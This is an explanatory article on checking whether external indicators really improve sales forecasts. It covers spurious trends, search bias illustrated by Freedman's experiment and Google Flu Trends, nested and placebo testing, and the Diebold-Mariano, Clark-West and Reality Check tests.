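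If the time trend or the drift gives the same gain as the index, the simpler model is the better choice because it avoids having to buy, clean or forecast the index. If half of the simulated series do as well as the index, its gain could easily be due to chance. Beating nearly all of them is meaningful evidence of a real signal, though the index may still have done so by chance.

Steps 2 and 3 are the same in some models. If the model works with monthly changes, a time trend with coefficient β adds β × t − β × (t − 1) = β to every change, which is a drift. As statsmodels' *SARIMAX and ARIMA* explains, a column of ones acts as a constant in a model of levels. In a model of changes, the column disappears because 1 − 1 = 0. To include a drift, the forecaster needs either the series 1, 2, 3, … or the software's constant option. The linear-trend option would put a linear trend in the changes,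 which becomes a curve in the levels.

A useful variant is to shift the indicator in time. Lagging the index in the first example by three months turns 20 + 0.5t into 18.5 + 0.5t, and the regression's constant changes to make up the difference. If the gain remains after shifts of three, six and nine months, it can't depend much on the index's timing. The gain from a real but slow-moving signal would also remain after a small shift, so larger shifts are more informative.

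*$t_0$* (2026), a paper on a general-purpose forecasting model, applies checks of this kind to a German price series. It shifts the two external inputs by up to 64 hours in either direction, shuffles their hours into random order, or drops them. Shuffling helps test whether a model uses the alignment between its inputs and its target. It's less useful for detecting a shared trend, because shuffling a rising index destroys both its trend and any signal, so the gain would vanish whichever one produced it.

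The substitution check can fail to identify a real cause. If sales and the cause both grew steadily through the test months, a time trend would forecast sales just as well, and only a period in which growth changed could separate them. The check can also pass a spurious indicator. If sales slumped in 2020 and then recovered, any index with the same slump would beat a straight time trend. For the cleaning-products study, the replacements should therefore include unrelated series that also fell and rebounded in the pandemic. Döring and colleagues report no such comparison, though their data would allow one and it would take much less computing than the forward selection did.

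### Prices and interest rates, goods and services

An indicator can pass checks on a very long run of past data and then fail. British producer prices and long-term interest rates rose and fell together for much of the period from 1720 to 1939. The economist Irving Fisher suspected in 1930 that a shared trend might explain the correlation, but when he removed straight-line and curved trends from separate subperiods, the remaining movements were still highly correlated. In Phillips's tests, the two series were also cointegrated, with a fairly stable coefficient from 1800 to 1940. The link then broke down, as prices have risen persistently since 1940, while interest rates rose until the mid-1970s and fell afterwards.

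American households' spending on goods and on services is a more recent case. Between 1929 and 2017, spending on goods grew about 15-fold after inflation and spending on services about 16-fold, according to *Real personal consumption expenditures* and the matching series for services from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The two also moved in the same direction every year from 1930 to 1940, including when they fell during the Depression, so the link wasn't only a shared trend. Incomes presumably drove both.

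In 2020 many people who couldn't go to restaurants or hotels bought things instead. The table shows household spending on services and on nondurable goods, the category that includes household cleaning products. Both series are calculated by chaining together FRED's annual inflation-adjusted growth rates, with 2019 set to 100.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 100 | 93.2 | 100.7 | 104.4 | 107.2 |
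| Nondurable goods | 100 | 103.4 | 112.3 | 112.4 | 113.3 |

A model that predicted goods would move one for one with services would have been 10 points too low in 2020 and 12 points too low in 2021. Using growth rates instead of levels would have helped in 2021, when services grew by 8.0% and nondurable goods by 8.6%. It would have failed again in 2022, when services grew by 3.7% and nondurable goods by 0.1%.

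The substitution check has mixed results here. A straight line fitted to total goods spending for 2015–2019, in current dollars from FRED's *Personal consumption expenditures*, forecasts $4.69 trillion for 2020 and $4.84 trillion for 2021. Actual spending was $4.71 trillion and $5.50 trillion. The trend line missed by less than 1% in 2020, when spending on services collapsed, and by 12% in 2021, partly because prices rose. No forecast that relied on pre-pandemic trends in goods or services could have anticipated goods spending in 2021.

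A services index used to forecast sales of goods in spring 2021 could have misled forecasters by the third quarter. In that quarter, services added about 3.6 percentage points to the annual growth rate of the American economy, while goods subtracted 2.2, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Selected NIPA Tables* (2022). Services were still reopening, and households had already started to buy fewer goods.

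## How does searching many candidates turn up a good indicator by chance?

A useless indicator sometimes lowers the forecast error by chance, and a search selects the indicators that do. The more candidates a forecaster tries, the larger the best chance improvement is likely to be. Trends make this worse, because the useless indicators that lower the error most are often the ones that drift the way sales do.

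### The luckiest of 48

Suppose a forecaster tests 48 indicators, the number Döring and colleagues took from Eurostat, and none of them is related to sales. At the 5% significance level, each one has a 95% chance of correctly failing the test. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 48 fail is 0.95⁴⁸, or about 9%. So there is a 91% chance that at least one passes, and on average 2.4 pass.

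Choosing by test error has a similar effect. Suppose a useless indicator makes the test error 3% worse on average, because the model has to estimate a coefficient it doesn't need, and that luck moves this figure with a standard deviation of 8 points. For n independent candidates, the luckiest should show a gain of about

best gain = 8 × m(n) − 3

where m(n) is the average size of the largest of n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 48 candidates, m is about 2.23 and the gain is about 15%.

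| Useless candidates | Average number that pass at 5% | Chance that at least one passes | Expected gain of the luckiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | −3% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 40% | 9% |
| 48 | 2.4 | 91% | 15% |
| 11,944 (all the series in the 48 datasets) | 597 | about 100% | 28% |
| 67,851 (the number in a study of tyre sales) | 3,393 | about 100% | 31% |

The 3% and the 8 points are illustrative, not estimates from any study, and the last two rows are rough because real forecast errors probably don't follow a normal distribution that far out. With these inputs, 86% of searches through 48 useless indicators would find a gain of at least 11%, the gain from the services index. On new months, the winning indicator would make the forecast 3% worse on average.

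The expected gain rises by 18 points as the number of candidates grows from one to 48, but by only another 16 as it grows from 48 to 67,851. A forecaster who tries a few dozen series is therefore not much safer than one who tries thousands.

Real candidates are correlated, so they act like a smaller number of independent ones. If the changes in test error have a correlation of ρ with each other, the luckiest candidate's expected gain becomes 8 × √(1 − ρ) × m(n) − 3. With ρ = 0.5, the expected gain for 48 candidates falls from 15% to about 10%, roughly what 11 independent candidates would give. But correlated candidates also share part of their luck, so in some searches most of the 48 seem to help at once. A forecaster might mistake this shared luck for confirmation from many sources.

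The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% level by the number of tests. Each of the 48 tests then uses a level of about 0.1%, so the t-ratio has to be beyond about ±3.3 instead of ±2. This keeps the chance of any false finding at 5% or less, even if the tests are correlated, but only if each test is valid on its own, and tests on drifting series aren't. The stricter cutoff also means that an indicator with a true t-ratio of 3, which is fairly strong, would fail about 60% of the time.

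### Freedman's experiment with pure noise

In 1983 the statistician David Freedman showed what happens when an analyst screens candidate predictors and then judges the ones that pass on the same data. He used 100 rows and 51 columns of independent random numbers, with one column as the target and the other 50 as possible predictors. He fitted a regression on all 50, kept the predictors that were significant at the 25% level, and fitted a new regression on those alone.

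Freedman ran this only ten times. Alexej (2017) ran it 1,000 times for the blog post *Freedman's paradox* and got these averages. The p-value is the probability of a fit at least this good if no predictor has any effect.

| | All 50 predictors | After screening |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| F-statistic for the whole equation | 1.05 | 3.28 |
| p-value | 0.50 | 0.011 |

The regression on all 50 predictors has an R² of 0.50, which is what 50 random predictors will produce on average with 100 values. The F-statistic allows for this, so it is not misleading. About 12 or 13 predictors should pass the screening. That many random predictors, chosen blindly, would reproduce about 12.5% of the variation. The ones that pass reproduce 31% because the screening kept those that happened to fit, and the F-test makes no allowance for this selection.

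Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, used 40 rows and 20 noise predictors, which is closer to the size of a company's sales record. They let a standard program add and drop predictors one at a time at the 15% significance level. The 95% confidence intervals for the predictors it kept contained the true effect, zero, only 42% of the time on average, instead of 95%.

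They also tried a predictor with a weak but real effect of 0.05. When the program kept it, the average estimate was 0.168, more than three times the true value, because an effect that weak passes the test only when chance inflates the estimate. So an indicator that performs worse than expected after a search may still be real, but its effect was probably smaller than the search suggested.

Lukacs and colleagues recommend averaging over many models instead of picking one. Each model is weighted by how well it fits, with a penalty for extra predictors, and a predictor's coefficient counts as zero in the models that leave it out. In their simulations, the resulting intervals contained the true value about 96% of the time. The method takes a lot of computation, though, because 20 candidates give 1,048,576 possible models and 48 give about 281 trillion. Lukacs and colleagues advise starting from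 a short list based on prior knowledge, the opposite of what Döring and colleagues advised.

### Google Flu Trends

The best-known example of this kind of search is Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008. It estimated how much flu there was in the United States from what people typed into Google. The target series was the percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, publishes with a delay of one to two weeks.

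Google's engineers took the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and tested each one separately in nine regions, fitting 450 million models in all. They had only 128 weeks of flu data per region, or 1,152 data points. They ranked the queries by average correlation and found that a model using the top 45 performed best on held-out weeks. Its correlation with the official figures averaged 0.90.

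Luck alone can't explain a figure that high. If the queries had been pure noise and the 1,152 points independent, the best of 50 million correlations would have been only about 0.17. But the points were far from independent, because they covered only four winters and the nine regions tend to have flu at roughly the same time. Any search term that peaks every winter would match them well. The top 100 queries included some about high school basketball, which is played in the same months. *The Parable of Google Flu*, a 2014 article in *Science* by David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy and colleagues, describes the first version as "part flu detector, part winter detector" and argues that the basketball queries should have been a warning.

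Google tested the model on weeks it had not used in the selection, from March 2007 to May 2008, and the correlation averaged 0.97. However, those weeks contained one more ordinary flu season, so a model that only detected winter would also have done well.

In spring 2009 a new strain of H1N1 flu spread out of season. The correlation between Google Flu Trends and the official data fell from 0.91 before the pandemic to 0.29 in the first wave, according to a study by Google and the CDC (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*). The model picked up about 3% of that spring's extra flu visits (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013, *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*).

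Nearly half of the search volume in the model concerned complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and people searched for these less than the model predicted. Searches for "symptoms of flu" kept tracking the official data. Many of the selected terms had therefore been reasonable proxies for flu in ordinary winters, so the fault was milder than choosing terms that matched by pure coincidence.

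Google replaced the model in September 2009 with one that used about 160 terms, more of them directly about flu. Olson and colleagues calculated that this version instead overstated the 2012–13 epidemic by a factor of 2.7, and Lazer and colleagues found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Lazer and colleagues mainly blame changes to the search engine, which had begun to suggest related searches and possible diagnoses to users. If they are right, we can learn little from these overestimates about the original search through 50 million terms.

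Lazer and colleagues also compared the estimates with a forecast based only on the CDC's previously published figures and the usual seasonal pattern.

| Forecast | MAE |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Lagged CDC data | 0.311 |
| Both combined | 0.232 |

Google's estimates were 56% less accurate than the lagged official data. Yet adding them to the official data lowered the error by 25%, so the searches did have predictive value. Google's mistake was to leave out past values of the series it was predicting. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) corrected the estimates using the previous three weeks of both series, which cut the mean squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. Google had already stopped publishing estimates in 2015, according to *Social media*, a paper on outbreak surveillance.

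### Why persistent series win searches

Search and persistence reinforce each other. *Is Stock Return Predictability Spurious?* (Ferson, Sarkissian and Simin, 2003) explains how this happens with share returns, and the argument also applies to sales.

Suppose sales and 12 of the 48 useless candidates are persistent, each with a correlation of 0.9 between one month's value and the next. Granger and colleagues found false relations between such series 53% of the time, compared with about 5% when one of the two isn't persistent. The 12 persistent candidates then produce about 6.4 false findings and the other 36 produce about 1.8, so nearly 80% of the false findings come from a quarter of the list. A forecaster who keeps the best match will therefore usually end up with a persistent series, for which the ordinary test is least reliable.

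In a model by Ferson and colleagues, returns combine a slowly changing expected return, which nobody can observe, with a large unpredictable part that hides it. An analyst tries several predictors unrelated to returns and keeps the one with the best fit. To make the candidates realistic, Ferson and colleagues drew 500 series at random from 10,866 American economic series. Half of them had a correlation of 2% or less between neighbouring months. The median correlation was 95% among 13 predictors of share returns from well-known academic studies, as one would expect if researchers had found them by searching.

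Eight of the 13 predictors had t-ratios beyond ±2. Six of the eight remained significant after Ferson and colleagues allowed for persistence alone, but none did once they also allowed for a search. They calculated how many candidates an analyst would need to have tried for each result to stop being significant. The highest number was five, for a predictor with almost no persistence and assuming no persistence in expected returns. When expected returns were highly persistent, the number for that predictor fell to one.

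These simulations don't prove that the researchers found their predictors by luck, and Ferson and colleagues think expected returns do vary. But they point out that the dividend yield, which became a prominent predictor in the 1980s, seems to have failed on data after 1990, and that the book-to-market ratio has weakened too.

Their preferred remedy is to subtract from each indicator the average of its own previous twelve months:

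adjusted indicatorₜ = indicatorₜ − (indicatorₜ₋₁ + … + indicatorₜ₋₁₂) / 12

This adjustment removes slow drift but keeps more information than month-to-month changes would. In an extreme case with 350 months and a correlation of 99% between neighbouring months, the right threshold for the t-ratio was 4.04 without the adjustment and 2.28 with it. Adding last month's return to the regression lowered the threshold only to 3.74. Share returns are mostly noise and sales usually aren't, so the adjustment may work less well for a product with smooth sales. It also doesn't correct for the number of candidates searched.

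### Repeating the search inside each training window

A search is part of the forecasting method, so a fair test has to include it. The procedure, which statisticians call nested selection, goes like this:

1. Choose a forecast origin and ignore everything after it.
2. Hold back the last part of the training months, for example the last twelve, and run the entire search on them, with the same candidates, lags and selection rule each time.
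3. Refit the winning model on all the training months and forecast the months after the origin.
4. Record the error, move the origin forward and start the search again from scratch.
5. Compare the average error with that of the own-history forecast from the same origins.

In the cleaning-products study, this would have meant fitting the models on the 52 months to April 2020, choosing indicators using the next twelve, and then forecasting from May 2021.

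Predictor selection is easy to get wrong. The app in *4Cast Lab* chose its predictors only once until a reviewer of the paper objected. The paper also simulated targets that were random walks, for which no model can beat a forecast of "no change". Reporting the best of ten models on the test data produced a false success in 32% of the simulated datasets. Choosing the model within the training period and then formally testing it against a simple benchmark did so in 0 to 1%, but this stricter procedure also misses more real gains.

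Nested selection scores a search on months the search did not use. The score applies to the search as a whole, so it can show that searching these 48 indicators tends to help, but not that the services index does. If the search picks a different indicator in each window, the choices are probably due to chance. However, when several candidates are nearly identical, the choice can switch between them while the forecast barely changes, so it helps to group similar series first.

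Short histories are a bigger obstacle, because holding back twelve of 28 training months leaves 16, which is too few to estimate both a seasonal pattern and an indicator's effect.

### A final period, used once

A forecaster who dislikes the result of a nested test can change the list of candidates and run the test again, and after enough attempts the result will again overstate the model's accuracy. Setting aside a final period before any analysis protects against this, even if nobody recorded the choices made along the way. The forecaster chooses the model, the benchmark and the gain that would count as success, then calculates the error on the final period once.

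A test on a single final year is noisy. With the illustrative figures from the 48-indicator example, a useless indicator would show some gain about 35% of the time. To keep that risk to 5%, a company would have to require a gain of about 10%. But an indicator with a true gain of 5% would reach that threshold only about a quarter of the time, so the company would reject most modestly useful indicators.

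Testing several similar finalists doesn't help much, since they tend to succeed or fail together. The final test period also has to differ enough from earlier periods to expose a coincidence. Google's held-out winter was too much like the winters before it, and a year in which sales continue their trend would be just as weak a test for a sales indicator.

### Placebo indicators

A forecaster can also directly measure how large a gain the search finds when none of the candidates helps predict sales. The placebo method does this by applying the substitution check to all the candidates at once and rerunning the whole search.

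1. Run the real search and record the winner's gain.
2. Replace all 48 indicators with placebos.
3. Run the same search on the placebos, with the same settings and the same test months, and record the best gain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 200 times.
5. Count the placebo searches that did at least as well as the real one, add 1, and divide by 201.

If 30 of 200 placebo searches match the real gain, the p-value is 31/201, or about 15%, and luck is a plausible explanation. With 48 candidates, 200 full runs of forward selection take about 235,000 fits, or 65 hours for each model and dataset at one second per fit. Stopping each run after the first indicator would cut that to under three hours.

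The placebos have to resemble the real series. *Covariate Selection Based on a Assumpton-free Approach to Linear Regression* (2019) shows that when independent normal noise replaces the predictors, the probability that the noise fits better is exactly the p-value of the ordinary F-test. Comparing a single indicator with noise placebos is therefore equivalent to running the F-test, and has the same weakness when the series are persistent.

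One way to make placebos is to shuffle the real indicators in blocks. With 64 months of data, the forecaster can cut each series into eight blocks of eight months and rearrange them at random, using the same order for all 48 series so that correlated candidates stay correlated. Shuffling keeps the movements within each block but destroys longer trends, so the placebos are less persistent than the originals and the real search looks better than it should.

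Simulation avoids that problem for series that wander. The forecaster draws past months at random, takes the changes in all 48 indicators from each of those months, and adds up each indicator's changes to form a new series. The new series keep the average drift and the links between candidates. For survey indices, which tend to return to their average, a model that uses last month's value as an input produces better placebos.

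Placebos allow for the number of candidates, the correlations between them and their persistence. Like the substitution check, they can still pass a spurious indicator after a shared shock such as the 2020 lockdowns. A short history is also a problem here, because estimates from a few dozen months usually understate how persistent a series is.

### Tests for the best of many models

The econometrician Halbert White published a formal test for this problem in 2000, the Reality Check, and Peter Hansen published a modified version in 2005, the test of superior predictive ability. Both ask whether the best of many models really beats a benchmark, here the own-history forecast. White's version works as follows:

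1. For every model and test month, subtract the model's error from the benchmark's, using absolute or squared errors. A positive difference means that the model did better.
2. Average the differences for each model, multiply by the square root of the number of months, and note the largest result.
3. Draw test months at random, with repeats and in blocks of neighbouring months, until there are as many as before. Use the same draw for every model.
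4. Recalculate each model's average, subtract its original average, multiply as before, and note the largest result. This is how big the maximum can get by chance when no model beats the benchmark.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these maxima that are larger than the original one.

Because every model uses the same draw, the test accounts for correlations between candidates. That makes it less conservative than the Bonferroni correction, which counts 48 near-copies as 48 separate chances.

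White's test sets its threshold as if every model were as good as the benchmark. Adding bad models therefore raises the threshold, and enough of them can keep the test from detecting a good one. Hansen's version divides each model's average improvement over the benchmark by its standard error and stops clearly inferior models from affecting the threshold, so it is more likely to detect a real improvement, as *On the Size Control of the Hybrid Test for Predictive Ability* (2020) explains. It is probably the better choice for a forecaster with a long list of indicators from a statistical office.

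Both tests need a reasonable number of test months. *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018), a study of call centres, applied Hansen's version to daily data with 999 draws, using blocks that were 29 days long, either on average or exactly. Twelve test months split into four blocks of three give only 35 different combinations of blocks, however many draws are made. A few very large orders can also distort the result. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026) proposes a modified test for cases where extreme values make the variance of the differences infinite. Using absolute instead of squared errors should also help.

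The tests also assume that the forecaster knows how many models the search tried. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) points out that this number is often unclear in modern work, because each result influences what the researcher tries next. Forward selection has this problem because the pairs it tries in the second round depend on which indicator won the first, so the test months help decide which models it tries. A placebo search that repeats every step, including the choice of the model's settings, would account for this, but it can't cover choices the researchers didn't record.

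## How should an indicator be tested on months it has not seen?

The forecaster should pick a series of past dates and, from each one, forecast sales with and without the indicator, using only figures that were available on that date. The difference between the two sets of errors is the indicator's predictive value. The cleaning-products study did much less, forecasting from only one date.

### Benchmarks from past sales

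Five cheap methods cover most products. In the formulas, yₜ is sales in the latest month and h is the number of months ahead.

- **Last value.** Every future month equals yₜ.
- **Seasonal last value.** Each month repeats the same month a year earlier, so the forecast is yₜ₊ₕ₋₁₂ for up to twelve months ahead.
- **Drift.** Sales keep growing at their average past rate, so the forecast is yₜ + h × (yₜ − y₁)/(t − 1).
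- **Exponential smoothing.** The forecast is a running level, α × yₜ + (1 − α) × the previous level, with extra terms for trend and season if the product needs them.
- **ARIMA.** This is SARIMAX without the indicators or the seasonal terms.

Repeating the last value is hard to beat when sales behave like a random walk, but it does badly for a product that sells mainly at Christmas. The forecaster should therefore run all five methods and choose the one with the lowest error on the months before the test. Choosing by error on the test months would bias the comparison against the indicator, because the lowest of five errors is partly due to luck.

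The benchmark can matter as much as the indicator. *Tactical sales forecasting using a very large set of macroeconomic indicators* (Sagaert, Aghezzaf and colleagues, 2017) studied a supplier to the tyre industry that used Holt-Winters, a form of exponential smoothing with a trend and a season. The company's method had an average MAPE of 18.6% over horizons of one to twelve months. Using the latest month's sales as the forecast gave 17.2%, and letting a program choose the form of exponential smoothing gave 15.3%. An indicator that lowered the error to 16% would have beaten the company's method, but not the smoothing chosen by the program, which used only past sales.

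### Many origins

Suppose a company has 84 months of sales. A rolling-origin evaluation could go like this:

1. Fit every model on months 1 to 60 and forecast months 61 to 72.
2. Add month 61 to the training data, fit the models again and forecast months 62 to 73.
3. Continue until the data run out, shortening the forecasts near the end.
4. Average the errors separately for each horizon.

If the forecaster found the indicator by searching, the search has to start afresh at each origin too.

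With N months of data and a first origin at month R, there are N − R − h + 1 forecasts at horizon h. If N − R = 24, that gives 24 forecasts one month ahead and 13 forecasts twelve months ahead. Neighbouring twelve-month forecasts share eleven of their twelve months, so one unexpected slump would spoil most of the 13. They are probably closer to two independent trials than to 13.

The training data can also keep a fixed length, dropping the oldest month each time a new one is added. This helps if the link between the indicator and sales has changed, but it leaves fewer months for estimating each coefficient. With only 60 months to start from, keeping every month seems the better default.

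### The indicator's future values

An equation that relates sales to the same month's index needs next month's index to forecast next month's sales. An ex post forecast uses that later reading, so nobody could have made it at the time. An ex ante forecast uses only the information the forecaster had by the forecast date.

Some inputs pose no difficulty because their future values are known in advance, such as public holidays and a company's own planned prices. *LightGTS-Cov* (Shang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts electricity prices and solar power, handles past-only inputs separately from those that extend into the future, such as weather forecasts and the next day's dispatch plans. The test has to use the weather forecasts issued at the time, because using the weather that actually occurred would make it an ex post test.

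Sagaert and colleagues measured how much this matters for the tyre supplier. Their best ex ante model had a MAPE of 15.1%, which fell to 13.8% when they gave it the indicators' later values. But the same change raised the MAPE of a simple regression on the single most highly correlated indicator from 20.3% to 23.5%, which they attributed to overfitting. An ex post test like this is useful because there is little point in forecasting an indicator that doesn't help even when its future values are known.

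### Long lags, or a forecast of the index

One way around the missing values is to use only lags at least as long as the horizon:

salesₜ₊ₕ = a + b × indexₜ + error

Each horizon needs its own equation, because a forecast made further ahead can use fewer of the known indicator values. Sagaert and colleagues had 67,851 indicators with up to twelve lags each, which gave 814,212 possible inputs for a forecast one month ahead but only 67,851 for a forecast twelve months ahead. They preferred using known values to forecasting the indicators because it adds no further forecast errors and lets actual turning points in the indicators feed into the sales forecast. However, an indicator that leads sales by two months is of little use in a forecast for next year.

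The alternative is to forecast the index and put that forecast into the equation. Ashley (1983), in *On the usefulness of macroeconomic forecasts as inputs to forecasting models*, showed when this does more harm than good. Measure sales y and the index x in the target month as deviations from their averages, and suppose

y = βx + u

where u is the part of sales unrelated to the index. Let x̂ be the forecast of the index and w = x̂ − x its error. The sales forecast is βx̂, so its error is

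y − βx̂ = u − βw

If w is unrelated to u, the mean squared error is

var(u) + β² × (mean squared error of x̂)

A forecaster who ignores the index forecasts average sales, and the mean squared error is then

var(u) + β² × var(x)

The two expressions differ only in the last factor. Including the index therefore helps only if the mean squared error of the index forecast is smaller than the variance of the index, which means the forecast has to be better than assuming that the index will be at its average.

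For example, if β = 2, the index has a standard deviation of 5 points, and var(u) = 100, then ignoring the index gives a mean squared error of 200.

| Typical error of the index forecast (points) | Index forecast used directly | Coefficient re-estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 136 | 126 |
| 5 | 200 | 150 |
| 6 | 244 | 159 |
| 8 | 356 | 172 |

The last column assumes that the error of the index forecast is also unrelated to the index. Under that assumption, the forecaster can reduce the coefficient from β to β × var(x)/(var(x) + var(w)), and even a poor forecast helps a little. So Ashley's condition applies when forecasters estimate β from the index's actual values and then insert a forecast, as is usual. A company that has kept old forecasts of the index can avoid the problem by regressing sales on those instead.

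Ashley found that macroeconomic forecasts from several sources commonly failed the condition more than a quarter or two ahead, with a few exceptions. Forecasts may have improved since 1983, and a smooth survey index is probably easier to predict than the growth of national output. *Testing for the usefulness of forecasts* (2011) offers formal tests of the condition. Meeting this condition is only a minimum, because the index forecast must also add to what can often be inferred about the index from past sales.

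If the index forecast comes only from the index's own past, forecasting the index first and then sales is nearly the same as regressing sales on the index h months earlier. Suppose the correlation between index values h months apart is 0.9ʰ. The best forecast of the index's deviation from its average h months ahead is then 0.9ʰ times its present deviation, which gives the same sales forecast as the regression. The share of the possible gain that remains is 0.9²ʰ, or 81% at one month, 53% at three months, 28% at six and 8% at twelve. Forecasting the index separately helps only if the forecast contains information that the index's past doesn't, such as an economist's view of a planned tax cut.

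Döring and colleagues could easily have checked the straight-line extensions in the cleaning-products study against Ashley's condition by extending the index from several earlier dates and comparing the errors with the index's variance.

### Publication dates and revisions

A test also has to use only readings that were available when the forecast would have been made. At the end of November, for example, the latest official industrial production figure is for September, so a forecast for December has to use a lag of three months rather than one. For a forecast h months ahead, the lag has to be at least h + d, where d is the number of months by which the latest reading trails the forecast origin. With the persistent index just described, a two-month delay cuts the surviving gain for a one-month forecast from 81% to 53%.

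Revisions are harder to handle than delays. *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index* (McGuckin and Ozyildirim, 2003) describes a 1991 study in which the economists Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch tested the US composite leading index, whose components include housing permits and share prices. The revised history of the index helped to predict industrial production, but the index as first published did not. Diebold and Rudebusch suspected that changes to the list of components explained the difference. If statisticians replace components that missed the last recession with ones that would have caught it, the revised index uses information that forecasters did not have at the time.

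McGuckin and Ozyildirim worked at the Conference Board, which publishes the index, so they had some stake in the answer. They found that most changes to the index's list of components reflected the availability and quality of data, or new research. But they concede that the 1996 revision removed two false recession signals, and they don't rule out that this makes the index's record look better than it should. They then tested the index as published, with its changing components, and it improved on forecasts from the target's own past. This doesn't conflict with Diebold and Rudebusch's result, because they forecast the monthly level of industrial production and its changes, while McGuckin and Ozyildirim forecast growth in a broad measure of current conditions.

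*Real‐time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011) found, using real-time data, that the leading index helped to predict growth in industrial production one to six months ahead from 1989 to 2009. The paper also warns against the common shortcut of combining the index as first published with the final figures for past production, because this obscures what the index can predict. Overall, the evidence suggests that the index does carry some real-time information about growth, though a test on revised data was a poor way to show this.

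A company can avoid the problem in future by saving each release of an index with its date. For past years, unadjusted survey results are probably safer than seasonally adjusted ones.

### Is the gain larger than the noise?

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test in 1995. For each test month, subtract the absolute error of the forecast with the indicator from that of the own-history forecast:

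dₜ = |e₁ₜ| − |e₂ₜ|

A positive d means that the indicator helped in that month. The forecaster can use squared errors instead. With P test months, an average difference d̄ and a standard deviation s, the statistic is

DM = d̄ / (s/√P)

which is a t-ratio for the average gain. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) credit the test's quick success to this simplicity and to its working with many measures of error.

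The services index had an average gain of about 0.7. Döring and colleagues don't publish monthly errors, so suppose the monthly differences have a standard deviation of 3. Over twelve months,

DM = 0.7 / (3/√12) = 0.7/0.87 ≈ 0.8

which is well within the range of chance, even before allowing for the search that found the index. To reach a ratio of 2 with the same average gain, the forecaster needs √P = 2 × 3/0.7, or about 74 months. That is still only an even bet, because the measured gain would fall short of the true one half the time. To have an 80% chance of reaching a ratio of 2 takes about 150 months.

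These figures assume that the differences in neighbouring months are independent. If their correlation is 0.5 and shrinks steadily as the months get further apart, the variance of the average triples and the test needs about 220 months instead of 74, which is more than 18 years. Few companies will ever have that much data on a single product. Pooling several products helps to the extent that their sales don't all rise and fall with the same customers.

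For forecasts h months ahead, the errors overlap, so the usual formula for the variance of the average adds the covariances between months up to h − 1 apart:

(γ₀ + 2γ₁ + … + 2γₕ₋₁)/P

where γₖ is the covariance between differences k months apart. This can go badly wrong in short tests. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that the estimate is frequently negative at sample sizes common in practice, and a negative variance makes no sense. With twelve forecasts, each twelve months ahead, the estimate is always exactly zero, because the formula then adds up every product of deviations from the average, and those deviations sum to zero. Harvey and colleagues examined estimators that can't turn negative, but no estimator can supply the missing information.

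### Why a useless indicator starts behind

The Diebold-Mariano statistic has a further problem when one model is nested in the other. A regression on past sales is nested in a regression on past sales and an index, because the two are identical if the index's coefficient is zero. If the index is useless, estimating its coefficient raises the larger model's expected squared error, so the average difference in squared error (smaller model minus larger) tends to be negative.

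Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, correct for this. Let f₁ be the own-history forecast and f₂ the forecast with the indicator. Since e₂ = e₁ + f₁ − f₂,

e₁² − e₂² = 2e₁(f₂ − f₁) − (f₁ − f₂)²

If the index is useless, e₁ is unrelated to the difference between the forecasts, so the term 2e₁(f₂ − f₁) averages about zero. The term −(f₁ − f₂)² can never be positive, and it is the cost of estimating the extra coefficient. Clark and West add it back:

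adjusted difference = e₁² − e₂² + (f₁ − f₂)²

The forecaster then calculates the average, divides it by its standard error and compares the result with 1.282 for a 10% test or 1.645 for a 5% test. The thresholds are one-sided because only an improvement counts. In 48 sets of simulations with useless predictors, a 10% test without the adjustment typically gave a false finding less than 1% of the time, so it would also miss many useful predictors. With the adjustment, the typical rate was 8%.

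Three invented months show what the adjustment does:

| Sales | Own-history forecast | Forecast with indicator | Difference in squared error | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94 | 98 | 32 | 48 |
| 100 | 98 | 106 | −32 | 32 |
| 100 | 98 | 96 | −12 | −8 |

The adjusted difference equals 2e₁(f₂ − f₁), so it is positive whenever the indicator moves the forecast in the right direction, however far it overshoots. In the month with the forecast of 106, the indicator tripled the error, but the adjusted difference was still positive. Over the three months, the average difference is −4 before the adjustment and +24 after it.

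The Clark-West test checks whether an index contains predictive information, so an index can pass without improving the forecasts. A company that wants lower errors next year should look mainly at the unadjusted gain. If the adjusted gain is clearly positive but the unadjusted gain is negative, the index probably carries a signal that the model overreacts to, and a smaller coefficient or a longer training record might make it worth using.

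The adjustment isn't needed when neither model contains the other, for example when the benchmark is exponential smoothing and the rival is a regression on an index. Sometimes it is hard to tell whether one model contains the other, and *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) offers tests that don't require the forecaster to decide this beforehand. All these thresholds assume a single candidate chosen in advance. After searching through several candidates, the forecaster needs a test designed for the best of many models.

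### Does holding back months waste data?

Econometricians disagree about how much to rely on tests using unseen months. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee argued in 1980 that a sound test "must rely primarily on the out-of-sample forecasting performance". Inoue and Kilian (2002) dispute this in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*.

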